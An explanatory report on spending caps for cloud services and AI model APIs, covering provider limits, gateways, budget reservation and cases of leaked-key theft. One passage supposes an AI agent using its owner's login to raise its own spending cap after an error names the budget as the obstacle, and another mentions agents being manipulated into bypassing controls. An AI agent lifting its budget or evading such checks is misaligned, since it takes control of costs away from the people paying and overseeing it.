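Storage explains much of the difference between AWS and Google. Keeping a customer's data costs money every day, even if nobody uses it. A provider that guarantees a cap on the whole bill must therefore either store the data at its own expense or eventually delete it. AWS seems to store the data without charge for 90 days and then delete it. Google never deletes the data but keeps charging for storage, so its cap can't cover the whole bill.

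Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, handles storage as Google does. It also lets customers set a budget for a whole team, which Google's caps do not allow. According to Vercel's *Spend Management*, a budget stops usage only if the customer switches on "Pause production deployments", which is available for team and project budgets. Vercel then checks spending every few minutes and takes the live site offline when spending reaches the budget, so visitors see an error page.

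Without that option, a customer only gets messages. Vercel notifies the customer's software each time spending reaches another 100% of the budget, up to 1,000%, which suggests that spending can reach ten times the budget.

Even with the option on, Vercel still bills for stored files and for preview versions of the site, which stay online. Pausing also doesn't stop calls to AI models through Vercel's gateway, a service that sits between callers and model providers. The gateway has separate budgets, which are more relevant to a customer whose main worry is an AI agent in a loop.

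### Who may set or lift a cap

A cap does little good if the person or program it is meant to restrain can remove it. On AWS, everyone with access to a project can see its limit, but only project owners can change it. Changes take effect immediately.

Google has two permissions for managing spending caps. `billing.budgets.configureSpendCap` applies to the billing account and suits a finance team. `billing.resourcebudgets.configureSpendCap` applies to a project and, together with the ordinary rights to read and edit that project's budgets, allows an engineer to set, change and lift the project's caps. An engineer could therefore lift a $1,000 cap that the finance team had set on the Gemini API in order to finish a job. Google emails billing administrators and project owners when a cap takes effect, so finance would at least know that the project had reached it.

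Google advises companies that write their own roles to add the new permissions to them. Until an administrator does so, someone who already manages budgets may be unable to lift a cap during an outage.

Only people with the owner or billing role can change a Vercel budget. Raising the budget doesn't restart paused projects, so an owner or billing user has to resume each one separately, even if a single team budget covers them all.

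AI agents make these permissions more important. Google and Vercel both let customers manage budgets through software as well as on a web page. An agent working under a project owner's login could raise its own cap with one command, perhaps after seeing an error message that identified the budget as the obstacle. In the AWS trial that Help Net Security describes, the agent logged the user in, installed the tools and created the permissions between services, without the user writing any rules himself. A cap can reliably restrain an agent only if the agent has its own credential with no right to change budgets.

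### Should caps be on by default?

The providers recommend their caps mostly for work that can be interrupted. AWS designed spend limits for experiments, learning and sandboxes (isolated test areas), and considers them suitable for a live service only where a brief pause is acceptable. Nambi suggests applying Google's caps to test or development environments. Microsoft tells customers to remove the Azure limit if they have services they don't want disrupted. All three caps can cause an outage, and those on AWS and Azure can also cause the loss of data or settings.

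On 3 October, the software developer Willison (2026) argued in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that caps should instead be on from the start, and that a customer who wants to go without one should have to tick a clearly worded box accepting the charges. He said that coding agents make it very easy to create software that costs money, often for people who have never run a cloud service, and that an email at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep while a faulty program runs up thousands of dollars in charges.

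Willison anticipates the objection that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. He expects most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but gives no survey or usage data to support this. He also reports hearing many stories of people who avoid AWS for personal projects because they fear such a bill. That is believable, but it is stronger evidence about individuals than about companies.

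A lot depends on what the cap would interrupt.

#### A sandbox

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to build a small tool in a sandbox, and a bug makes the tool call a paid service at $50 an hour for eight hours overnight, costing $400. If a $20 limit takes effect promptly, the developer loses perhaps seven and a half hours of worthless output from a broken tool.

The argument about outages is very weak for sandboxes, because nobody depends on them. Losing data is a fair concern, since a sandbox may contain a custom model or the only copy of some results. But that risk comes from two AWS design choices, an optional control that deletes weights and a rule that deletes data after 90 days. Google's caps delete nothing. Willison's case is very strong for sandboxes, as long as the default cap leaves the destructive options off.

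#### A live shop

Suppose an online shop spends $20 a day on cloud services, and its owner sets a cap of $600, its normal spending for a 30-day month. By the morning of Black Friday, 27 November 2026, the shop has spent $520. Traffic that day is five times the usual level and costs $100, spread evenly over 24 hours. The shop reaches its cap at about 7 p.m. and goes offline.

If the shop was making $400 an hour in profit, it loses about $1,900 by midnight. Leaving it running until the end of the month would have cost $80 more than the cap. The providers are clearly right in this case. Help Net Security makes a similar point about AWS's limit, which is that the visitors who make an application worth keeping online also use up its budget. A hostile visitor could close the shop on purpose by sending enough traffic to exhaust the budget.

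But the problem here is the size of the cap. If the owner had set it at $6,000, ten times the normal bill, the busy Friday would not have come close to it. If someone had instead stolen a key that morning and spent $1,715 an hour, the shop would have reached the cap after about three hours and twelve minutes. The owner would face a loss of around $5,500 plus any overshoot, and a closed shop, but many small shops could survive that. Without a cap, the same theft could run through the weekend until 9 a.m. on Monday and cost well over $100,000, which many small shops could not survive.

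Stopping is worth it when the unwanted spending per hour is larger than the profit the shop loses per hour by being offline. On the busy Friday, the cloud bill is about $4 an hour and the profit is $400, so stopping would lose far more than it saves. During the theft, the spending is more than four times the profit. A cap distinguishes these cases only by total spending, so it has to be well above any plausible busy month.

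On Google Cloud, the owner could cap only the Gemini API that answers customers' questions. If that cap took effect, the chat assistant would stop but the checkout would continue. On AWS, the limit would close everything in the project, so the owner would have to put the assistant in a separate project to keep the checkout running.

The consultant Heaton (2026) gives similar advice in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*. He describes a cap as a choice between two failures, a stopped service and a growing bill, and recommends that a business sort everything it runs by which failure it would prefer. He says test environments and internal tools should stop, while a live shop on its busiest day probably shouldn't and needs an alert that reaches someone who can act. His advice is sensible, but he assumes that the business knows what it runs. He admits that most businesses have never done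 this sorting, and the default matters most for them.

#### Which default, and for whom

New accounts seem better off with a default cap than with none, provided the cap is well above expected use and triggers no destructive steps. New customers run little that anyone depends on, and they are the least likely to have set up alerts properly. AWS is already close to this. Help Net Security describes setting a limit as part of moving to a paid plan, although AWS's own documentation allows projects without one.

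If a provider switched on caps for all existing accounts at once, it would have to guess a safe ceiling for hospitals, banks and airlines as well as hobbyists, and some guesses would be wrong. The provider would find it hard to defend an outage caused by a cap the customer hadn't chosen. Asking every existing customer to choose or decline a limit by a certain date would achieve most of what Willison wants with much less risk.

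The AWS estimate error of July 2026 is a further reason for caution. It happened before spend limits existed, but if the same error now reached the system that enforces them, AWS could pause many healthy projects within hours of each other. People reacted badly even without automation. Engadget's *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* quotes a Reddit user who "panicked and destroyed everything on this account". A provider that turns caps on for everyone would need a check that rejects absurd figures before they trigger the caps.

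So far, at least one large provider has changed its default for alerts but not for caps. Cloudflare's *Budget alerts now on by default for Pay-as-you-go accounts* (2026) announced in June that the company would create a $10 alert for eligible customers who had none. Cloudflare processes usage once a day and sends the alert the day after spending passes the threshold. It describes the alert as informational only.

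## Limits on model APIs: prepaid credit, spend limits and gateways

Spending on an AI model is easier to limit than spending on a whole cloud account. The cost of a call depends mostly on the number of input and output tokens, and the caller can count the input before sending it and cap the output. A customer can limit the total by paying in advance, setting a monthly limit in the provider's account settings, or sending calls through a gateway that checks a budget. An unattended agent probably needs at least two of these.

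### Prepaid credit and auto-recharge

New customers of OpenAI's API pay in advance. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the smallest purchase is $5 and the default is $10. The credit works like Google's, and the balance can likewise fall slightly below zero, so a developer who buys only $10 of credit can lose roughly $10.

OpenAI turns on auto-recharge by default during setup. Suppose a developer leaves it on and sets it to restore the balance to $50 whenever it falls below $10. At 6 p.m. on Friday, with $50 in the account, a faulty program starts using $20 of credit an hour. OpenAI charges the card about $40 every two hours, and by 9 a.m. on Monday the program has used $1,260 of prepaid credit. The developer is no better off than with a postpaid account, except that the roughly thirty card charges could serve as a warning.

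An optional monthly recharge limit restores the bound. With it, the most an account can spend in a month is:

**opening balance + monthly recharge limit + credit bought by hand + overshoot**

With a recharge limit of $100, the faulty program would stop after spending about $150, around 1:30 a.m. on Saturday. The limit restricts credit purchases, not usage, so a customer who already holds $2,000 of credit could lose all of it in a day. Large balances are also a poor idea because the credit, like Google's, expires after a year.

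A declined card also stops usage once the prepaid balance runs out, and OpenAI emails the customer when a recharge payment fails. This doesn't help customers on monthly billing. They can buy credit too, but OpenAI only uses it to reduce their invoice, so running out presumably just makes the invoice larger.

### Monthly limits in the provider's settings

OpenAI first offered a monthly spending cap for each project in May 2024 and stated on screen that it would reject requests above the cap. Willison (2024) welcomed the feature in *15th May 2024* because it let developers publish odd public demos without risking bankruptcy if one became popular.

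In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI customer describes setting a $1 budget on a test project, receiving a warning email and continuing to make calls without restriction. The customer reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits were no longer hard, meaning that they no longer blocked calls. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists hard limits for organizations and projects as a new feature on 22 July 2026.

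Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, says OpenAI removed its old caps earlier that year. He argues that a seller can turn spending caps on and off to suit its own billing. He offers no evidence of OpenAI's reasons, and he writes for Torii, which sells subscription management software. Still, a customer who set a cap in 2024 and never checked it again would have had a limit on the settings page that no longer stopped spending.

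In the current version, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the customer enters a monthly amount and can then turn on a separate setting, "Enforce a hard limit". Requests continue past the amount unless that setting is on, in which case OpenAI refuses them until the next month or until someone raises or removes the limit. An organization limit covers every project, a project limit covers only that project's traffic, and both can apply to the same request. OpenAI says that enforcement takes a moment and that spending can slightly exceed the limit, but gives no figure for the delay or the excess.

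An administrator can also delete the organization's hard limit with a single API call, as OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows. The call requires an admin key, which an ordinary agent does not need.

#### Ceilings that the providers assign

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also set their own monthly spending ceilings, based mainly on how long a customer has been paying and how much they have paid. They do this partly to limit fraud and their own credit risk. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the exact amounts for its tiers, and Google published amounts for the Gemini API in spring 2026.

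| | Ceiling the provider assigns | Limit the customer can set | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Depends on the customer's usage tier | Organization or project | "Not instantaneous" |
| Anthropic | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, or none on custom terms | Organization or workspace | None given |
| Google AI Studio | $250, $2,000, or from $20,000 to over $100,000 | Project | About 10 minutes |

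The assigned ceiling limits a new customer's losses without any setup. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a thief or a faulty loop can cost at most about $500 a month. This protection weakens over time because providers move customers to tiers with higher ceilings as their spending and payment history build up.

Per-minute token quotas don't prevent large bills. On the lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows two million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. Assuming prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a program using the full quota would cost $20 a minute and reach the tier's $500 spending ceiling in 25 minutes. On the highest standard tier, it could cost $100 a minute and reach the $200,000 ceiling in about 33 hours. Anthropic also restricts how quickly a customer's usage can grow, so a sudden burst would take somewhat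 longer to reach these ceilings. A customer on the highest tier who normally spends $3,000 a month should set a lower limit of its own.

Anthropic's workspaces, which work much like OpenAI's projects, can have separate limits. But a limit on the default workspace, which every organization has, may not count or stop usage from Anthropic's web console, some employees' coding tools or agent sessions that Anthropic hosts. The organization's limit covers all of these. A company that runs hosted agents in the default workspace and sets only a workspace limit may therefore have no limit on those agents except the tier's ceiling.

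#### Google AI Studio

Google's caps in AI Studio each cover one project's Gemini API use and are separate from the Google Cloud spend caps described earlier. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay in enforcing them at about ten minutes and says customers are responsible for anything spent in that time. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost $100.

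A cap can also stop usage too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user complains that Google had been refusing requests for about fifteen hours although the project had spent only ¥9,089. One complaint without a reply from Google is little evidence of how often this happens, and the cause could be ordinary, such as usage not yet included in the displayed total.

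#### What the program receives

When a program reaches a spending limit, the provider usually refuses its requests with error code 429, which normally means that the caller is sending requests too fast and should try again shortly. Many programs retry automatically, so one that has used up its monthly budget may keep retrying for weeks.

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists more detailed codes that distinguish an exhausted balance, a limit the customer set and a limit OpenAI assigned. Retrying doesn't help with any of them. Anthropic returns a 400 error when a customer reaches an organization limit that the customer set. At the tier's ceiling, it returns a 429 error that omits the usual waiting time. An agent should read these details, stop and notify a person.

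### A limit on one run

An agent can use up a whole monthly limit in one night, so some providers also limit a single run, meaning one task from start to finish.

Anthropic hosts agents for its customers and calls each run a session. A customer can set a dollar budget when creating a session. Anthropic's *Session budgets* explains that the platform adds up the session's tokens, web searches and running time at list price and checks the total before each new model request. Once the total reaches the budget, the session pauses and keeps its files and history. The session resumes if the customer raises or removes the budget. Customers cannot add a budget to an existing session or restore one they have removed.

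The platform lets a request finish if it began under the budget, so the total can end slightly above it. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this with an agent that writes a market report on a budget of ten cents. The agent made eleven tool calls, including ten web searches, and paused after spending twelve cents, before it had started writing the report. Avilla then raised the budget to $5, and the agent finished at $1.83. It had overshot the first budget by only two cents, but that budget was about eighteen times too small. Anyone setting a budget for a new kind of task will probably have to run the task a few times to learn what it costs.

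The overshoot can be larger when a session has several agents, which Anthropic calls threads, working in parallel. They share one budget, and each may have a request in progress when the session reaches it. With twenty threads and requests of up to $0.30 each, the session could end almost $6 over budget.

#### AWS's controls for AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for using AI models from various companies, and AgentCore is its part for building and running agents. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) introduces two kinds of control that AWS added to AgentCore in August 2026. One limits each user's requests, tokens and open connections per second or per minute. The other is a policy that takes account of earlier actions in the same session. For example, it can add up an agent's purchases and refuse the next one when the total reaches a budget, even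 if that purchase would be allowed on its own.

AWS measures connections, requests and tokens because agents run up costs in different ways. A program that retries a failing tool sends many requests, while one long piece of reasoning uses many tokens in a single request. AWS enforces these controls outside the agent's code, so an agent that makes a mistake or is manipulated can't bypass them.

Rate limits restrict how fast an account can spend, not its total for the month. Even 100,000 output tokens a minute, at $25 per million, would come to $108,000 over 30 days.

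AgentCore can also limit each invocation, which is a single call that starts an agent. AWS's *Observability and cost controls* gives defaults of 75 cycles of reasoning and action and a running time of one hour. There is no default limit on tokens, and none of the settings is in dollars. An agent typically sends its whole conversation to the model again in each cycle. If the conversation averages 100,000 tokens and input costs $5 per million, 75 cycles cost $37.50, excluding output and any discount for repeated text. That may be acceptable for one invocation a day, but a thousand would cost $37,500.

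#### Why a run limit doesn't limit the month

Anthropic lets a customer attach a budget to a deployment, which starts sessions automatically, but each session gets the full amount, so the total depends on the number of sessions. If the budget is $20 and incoming customer emails start 50 sessions a day, the deployment can spend $1,000 a day, or $30,000 in a 30-day month, without any session exceeding its budget. A fault that starts sessions by mistake can add up to $20 for each extra session.

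A customer can set both a session limit and a monthly limit. With limits of $20 a session and $3,000 a month, one bad session costs about $20, and all sessions together cost no more than about $3,000. With only the monthly limit, one bad session could use the whole month's budget. AWS similarly recommends several levels of budget for agents, enforced outside the agent's control loop.

Baker usefully distinguishes limits on a run from limits on a billing period, but the providers don't divide neatly between the two. Baker puts Anthropic and AWS in the first group and OpenAI and Google in the second, although Anthropic also offers monthly limits and AWS has since added dollar budgets through a gateway.

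### Gateways with dollar budgets

A gateway can set separate budgets for people, teams or agents that share one provider account, usually in finer detail than the provider's own limits allow. It can also cover several providers.

Cloudflare (2026) added spending limits to its AI Gateway on 5 June, as an open beta for all its customers. A customer can set a daily, weekly or monthly budget for a model, a provider or a label such as a team's name. The gateway calculates the cost of each request from the model's price and keeps a running total. When spending reaches the limit, the gateway blocks further requests or, if the customer prefers, forwards them to a cheaper model. Forwarding requests lets people keep working and slows spending, but it doesn't cap the total.

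The labels are a weak point because the customer's own application attaches them and, according to Cloudflare, the gateway accepts them without checking. A program that belongs to "interns" but labels its requests "research" draws on the research budget. Cloudflare was testing a stricter version with selected customers, in which each person or agent signs in and the gateway takes the name from the login.

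Vercel's gateway added budgets for teams and projects on 31 July. It previously offered them only for individual API keys (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, 2026, *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets*).

AWS announced Amazon Bedrock Gateway on 1 December 2026. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said at the company's annual conference that customers were pausing promising agent projects because they couldn't be confident about costs. *AWS re:Invent* (Goldstuck) quotes him as saying that each user, group and application gets a dollar budget "enforced before a request ever gets to the model". For example, a research department could have a large budget and interns a small one. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports AWS's promise that companies can "stay confident spend won't exceed what they planned".

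This is an improvement for Bedrock customers, who previously had to build something similar themselves. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide on AWS's community site, describes two versions. One reads AWS's billing records, which arrive about an hour late, and costs about $3.50 a month to run. The other reads the logs of model calls almost immediately and costs about $15.50 a month. Both block the user after the spending has been recorded.

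Garman doesn't say whether the gateway accounts for what requests already in progress will cost. If it doesn't, it can check the budget before every request and still exceed it.

### Reserving money before each request

A gateway can keep to its limit by setting money aside for each request before forwarding it, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. It needs two running totals. Settled spending is the cost of requests that have finished, and reserved spending is the most that the requests still in progress could cost. The gateway admits a new request only if:

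**settled spending + reserved spending + worst-case cost ≤ limit**

The worst-case cost of the new request is:

**input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price**

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Count the input tokens, read the maximum output that the caller has set, and calculate the worst-case cost.
2. Test the condition. If it holds, add the worst-case cost to reserved spending. If not, refuse the request.
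3. Forward the request to the model.
4. When the response arrives, subtract the worst-case cost from reserved spending and add the actual cost to settled spending.

The gateway has to do all of step 2 as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both read the old totals and pass.

#### An example with forty requests

Suppose the limit is $100 and settled spending is $99.50. Forty requests arrive at once, perhaps from an agent that has split a job into forty parts. Each request has 10,000 input tokens and may produce up to 10,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the worst-case cost per request is $0.05 + $0.25 = $0.30.

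A gateway without reservations checks each request against the settled total, which stays at $99.50 for all forty because none has finished. Even with the request's worst-case cost added, the total is only $99.80, which is under the limit, so the gateway forwards all forty. If each uses its full allowance, they cost $12 together and the total reaches $111.50.

With reservations, the first request passes because $99.50 + $0 + $0.30 = $99.80, which is under the limit. The gateway then reserves $0.30 for it. For each of the other 39 requests, the sum is $99.50 + $0.30 + $0.30 = $100.10, which is over the limit, so the gateway refuses them.

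If the admitted request costs $0.12, settled spending becomes $99.62 and the reservation disappears. If the agent then resends one of the refused requests, the sum is $99.92 and the request passes. If that request also costs $0.12, settled spending rises to $99.74. Another request of the same size would bring the sum to $100.04, so the gateway refuses it. This leaves $0.26 unspent, which a smaller request could still use.

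#### What existing products do

Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that companies run themselves to share one account among their developers. The gateway checks each developer's limits and spending so far before every request, and adds the cost after the response. The document doesn't mention reserving money for requests in progress, so forty simultaneous requests from one developer could probably all pass, as in the example. Anthropic calls the result a circuit breaker and not an invoice, which is fair, since an overshoot of a few dollars hardly matters if the limit is $500.

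The token limits in AgentCore come closer to a reservation. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* explains that the gateway estimates a request's input tokens and deducts them from the allowance before calling the model, then corrects the figure when the provider reports actual usage. It doesn't deduct output tokens in advance, though output often costs more than input and accounts for $0.25 of the $0.30 in the example above. AWS also applies this method to tokens per minute, not to a dollar budget.

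A Bedrock Gateway customer can check how its budgets work by giving a test user a $1 budget, sending a large batch of requests at once and looking at the total spend afterwards.

#### The price of a strict limit

Reservations can block work that the customer could afford. If callers leave the maximum output at 100,000 tokens, each request reserves $2.50 for output alone. Forty of them would reserve an entire $100 budget, even if each answer costs only five cents. A strict gateway therefore works well only if callers set realistic maximums.

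The worst-case formula also needs some additions in practice:

- **Searches and tools.** Anthropic charges one cent for each web search, on top of tokens. The gateway has to limit the number of searches per request and reserve money for them.
- **Price steps.** Some models cost more when the input exceeds a certain length, so the gateway has to apply the higher price to the whole request.
- **Estimated input.** AWS uses a general-purpose token counter, and a particular model may divide the same text into more tokens. A small safety margin covers the difference.
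- **Lost connections.** If a caller disconnects halfway through an answer, the provider may still charge for it. Releasing the reservation immediately would make the total too low.

The database that holds the totals can also fail. Anthropic's gateway allows two seconds to read a developer's spending. If the database doesn't respond in that time, the gateway forwards the request by default, so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. Customers can instead set it to refuse requests until the database recovers. The default is sensible for a team of trusted developers, but refusing is safer for unattended agents, because nobody would be there to notice that a long database fault had removed the limit.

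### What a gateway misses

A gateway can only count calls that go through it. If a developer with a separate API key or a thief with a copied one calls the provider directly, the cost appears on the same bill but not in the gateway's total. The remedy is to keep the provider's key inside the gateway, give people and agents only credentials for the gateway, and delete old keys.

A spending limit at the provider also covers forgotten keys that bypass the gateway. If a gateway caps total OpenAI usage at $3,000 a month, the company could set OpenAI's organization limit at $3,500 to leave room for normal overshoot. Calls made with a forgotten key would count toward the $3,500 and stop when it was reached, but the gateway's users would lose access at the same time.

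In Anthropic's gateway, an organization limit applies to each developer separately rather than to a shared pool. An administrator who enters $500 a month for a company with 200 developers has authorized up to $100,000 a month.

Many employees use the same models through subscription applications. That spending does not pass through an API gateway and has separate limits. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*, for example, sets limits for each member of a Claude Enterprise plan.

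Costs outside the model API are a bigger gap for agents. An agent can spend $2 on tokens deciding to start ten large virtual machines that may cost $2,000 by the end of the week, and the gateway records only the $2. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a software vendor, describes an agent that ran up an AWS bill by setting up computing infrastructure through tool calls. He points out that the limit on model calls worked as documented, since starting a server isn't a model call.

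AgentCore's gateway handles some tool calls as well as model calls, so a policy there could refuse a request to start machines. The policy can't block the request if the agent bypasses the gateway and calls AWS directly with an ordinary credential. Cutting off access to the model also doesn't stop machines that are already running. If an agent starts ten machines on Monday and reaches its token budget on Tuesday, the machines keep running.

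## Leaked keys

A thief who copies an API key can call the provider directly, bypassing any check in the owner's application or gateway, and the provider charges each call to the owner.

Developers leak keys by leaving them in code that they later publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site, or by building them into web pages and phone apps that anyone can download and inspect. Thieves also steal keys with malware. According to @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* (2026), which summarizes a Google threat report from September, some password-stealing programs now read the settings files of AI tools on developers' computers, where keys often sit in plain text.

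Even a careful developer can publish a key by accident. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a Google customer describes keeping a key out of the source code and in a separate settings file, as security guides recommend. But Vite, the tool that prepared the website for publication, copies settings whose names start with "VITE_" into the code that visitors' browsers download. The project had been idle since November when, on 28 April, somebody used the key to run up about $6,000 in charges in 40 minutes. The customer's budget alert went off, but the charges continued until Google suspended the project.

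Thieves use programs to search public pages and code for keys, then check which ones work. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that collected keys from GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger the owners' alerts. A working key can then stay on a list for days before anyone uses it heavily.

### Maps keys that became Gemini keys

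For more than ten years, Google told developers that some of its keys were not secret. A website with a Google map includes a key in the page so that Google knows which project to charge. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that Google instructs Maps developers to put the key directly in the page's HTML, and that it describes Firebase keys as "not secret" in its checklist for Firebase, its platform for building apps.

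The Gemini API accepted keys of the same format. Leon explains what followed in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked credentials.

1. A developer creates a key for Maps and puts it on a public page. By default the key is "unrestricted", so it is valid for every API that the project has enabled.
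2. Years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project, perhaps for an internal prototype.
3. The old key now works for Gemini as well, and Google does not warn anyone.

Anyone who copies the key from the page can run Gemini at the owner's expense and read any files the project has stored through the Gemini API.

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Leon's team used it to retrieve a list of Gemini models.

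The count covers only one archive of web pages. CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* examined the 10,000 most-installed Android apps and found 32 more such keys in 22 of them. One belonged to ELSA Speak, an English-learning app, and gave access to a list of audio files that probably contained users' speech. Both companies make scanning tools and benefit from alarm about leaked keys. Neither count shows how many of the keys thieves had used.

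Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behavior was intended. Truffle Security then sent examples from Google's own websites, and on 2 December Google reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December Google had begun blocking the exposed keys from accessing Gemini. It had not fixed the underlying design when Truffle Security published its findings in February 2026.

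Google introduced the fix in stages. On 7 May, the Gemini API began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant, according to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*. On 19 June, it stopped accepting any unrestricted keys, as Google announced on its forum. Google also set September 2026 as the date for rejecting all keys of the old type. The replacement, called an auth key, uses the identity of a service account (an account for a program, not a person) and works only with Gemini by default.

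Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) says that Google's fix resolves the core problem, and for Maps keys it does. The fix would not have prevented the $6,000 loss, because that customer had created the key for Gemini. A copied auth key should still work until Google detects the leak or the owner disables the key.

### A theft at a Brazilian tire shop

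The clearest record of such a theft is a 2026 forum thread, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, in which a man named Lúcio describes what happened to his family's tire shop, which normally paid Google about $44 a month. He reconstructed the attack from Google's audit logs and monitoring data. The figures are his own, but his account is much more detailed than most victims' accounts. The times below are in UTC, and the charges are in Brazilian reais.

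| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2021 | Lúcio creates an unrestricted key for the map on the shop's website |
| 27 December 2025 | He enables the Gemini API through AI Studio to build a small internal app |
| 8 and 9 June 2026 | Someone makes one Gemini call a day with the 2021 key |
| 10 June, 12:00 | Someone makes a test run of 104 calls |
| 15:00 to 16:00 | 515,226 calls |
| 15:22 | Google charges the shop's card R$2,000 |
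| 15:26 | Google charges R$5,000 |
| 15:37 | Google charges R$10,000 |
| 15:53 | Google charges R$20,000 |
| Soon afterwards | The next charge fails because the card has reached its credit limit |
| 16:00 to 17:00 | 78,886 calls, after which the attack ends |
| 20:23 | Lúcio disables the Gemini API |

The four charges came to R$37,000, or about $7,500, and Google had another $6,500 pending. Google raised the threshold at which it charged the card from R$2,000 to R$20,000 in 31 minutes, apparently treating each successful payment as a reason to extend more credit.

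At the first hour's pace, the second hour's calls would have taken only about nine minutes. The attack therefore probably stopped shortly after 16:00, which fits with Google cutting off service once the card failed, though there is no proof of this in the thread. If so, the attack cost about $200 a minute. The card's limit stopped Google from collecting more that day, but the shop still faced the remaining $6,500.

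Lúcio says an automated warning of suspicious activity arrived two hours after the attack and the billing data took ten hours to appear. The probes on 8 and 9 June cost almost nothing, so no budget alert could have caught them. But a Maps key should not call Gemini, and a monitoring rule that reported any Gemini call by that key would have given him two days' notice.

### Revocation and late charges

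Revoking a leaked key quickly may make little difference to the bill. CloudSEK describes a 24-year-old developer who received an alert at $40 and revoked all his keys within ten minutes. The bill still reached $15,400, because Google's cost data was about 30 hours behind. To run up the rest of the bill in those ten minutes, the thief would have had to spend around $92,000 an hour, several times the rate in the Brazilian theft. Almost all of the money had probably been spent before the alert arrived. CloudSEK took the story from public forum posts, and TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'* relies on CloudSEK, so both reports depend on the developer's own account.

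Billing delays can also make it hard to tell whether revocation worked. CloudSEK describes a small Japanese company that paused the API after seeing about $44,000 in charges. The total still rose to about $128,000 by late the next day. CloudSEK concludes that Google does not cut off access immediately, but the total would also have risen if usage had stopped at once and Google was still counting earlier usage. Request metrics could show whether requests continued after the pause.

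The best-known theft happened in Mexico on 11 and 12 February 2026. A company of three developers that normally spent $180 a month received $82,314 in charges over 48 hours, about 38 years of its usual spending. The $1,715 an hour used in the calculations above comes from this case. One of the developers described it on Reddit under the name RatonVaquero. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* and Techzine all cover that post, so the figure comes from one person's account.

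The accounts differ in some details. Techzine says most of the cost came from two Gemini 3 Pro models, while CloudSEK names Gemini 2.0 Pro and dates the theft to 2025. It is unclear how the thief got the key. Some Reddit users suspected an old public key like those Truffle Security had found.

The Mexican team deleted the key, disabled the Gemini APIs and replaced its other credentials. Google advises roughly the same steps, but to avoid an outage, it tells customers in its leak checklist to create a new key, update the application and disable the old key only once the new one works. If a theft continued during a two-hour update, it would cost $3,430 at $1,715 an hour, and around $24,000 at the Brazilian rate. During a theft, it is better to disable the key first, unless the application earns more per hour than the thief is spending.

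### A ceiling that rose during the theft

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, lost about $18,400 overnight despite a monthly spending ceiling on his account. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* bases its account on his LinkedIn and Reddit posts.

Davies says nobody copied his key. Months earlier he had published an app from AI Studio to Cloud Run, with his Gemini key in its settings. The app had a public web address, which he had not shared. An attacker found the address and sent it more than 60,000 requests. Google's software added the key to each request and passed the request to Gemini.

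His budget of A$10 (about $7) was only an alert. The actual ceiling was the one Google assigns to each account based on its payment history. Tom's Hardware gives it as $2,000 in the article and $1,400 in the headline, presumably the same sum in Australian and US dollars. Google moves accounts to the next tier when their spending passes a threshold, given as $1,000. The attacker's usage passed that threshold, so Google raised the ceiling to at least $20,000 during the attack.

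An assigned spending cap protects a customer only if the account doesn't yet qualify for a higher one. Under Google's rule, the stolen usage counted as ordinary growth. By the time Davies read the alert the next morning, Google had charged his card A$10,000, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to customer support. Google has reportedly waived the charges.

### The market for stolen access

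In May 2024 Sysdig, a cloud security company, described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, on victims' accounts. It called the practice LLMjacking. Sysdig's Crystal Morin says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that thieves at first mostly wanted free use for themselves and later turned to underground marketplaces. Sysdig has since compared the trade to cryptomining, in which criminals use other people's computers to produce digital currency.

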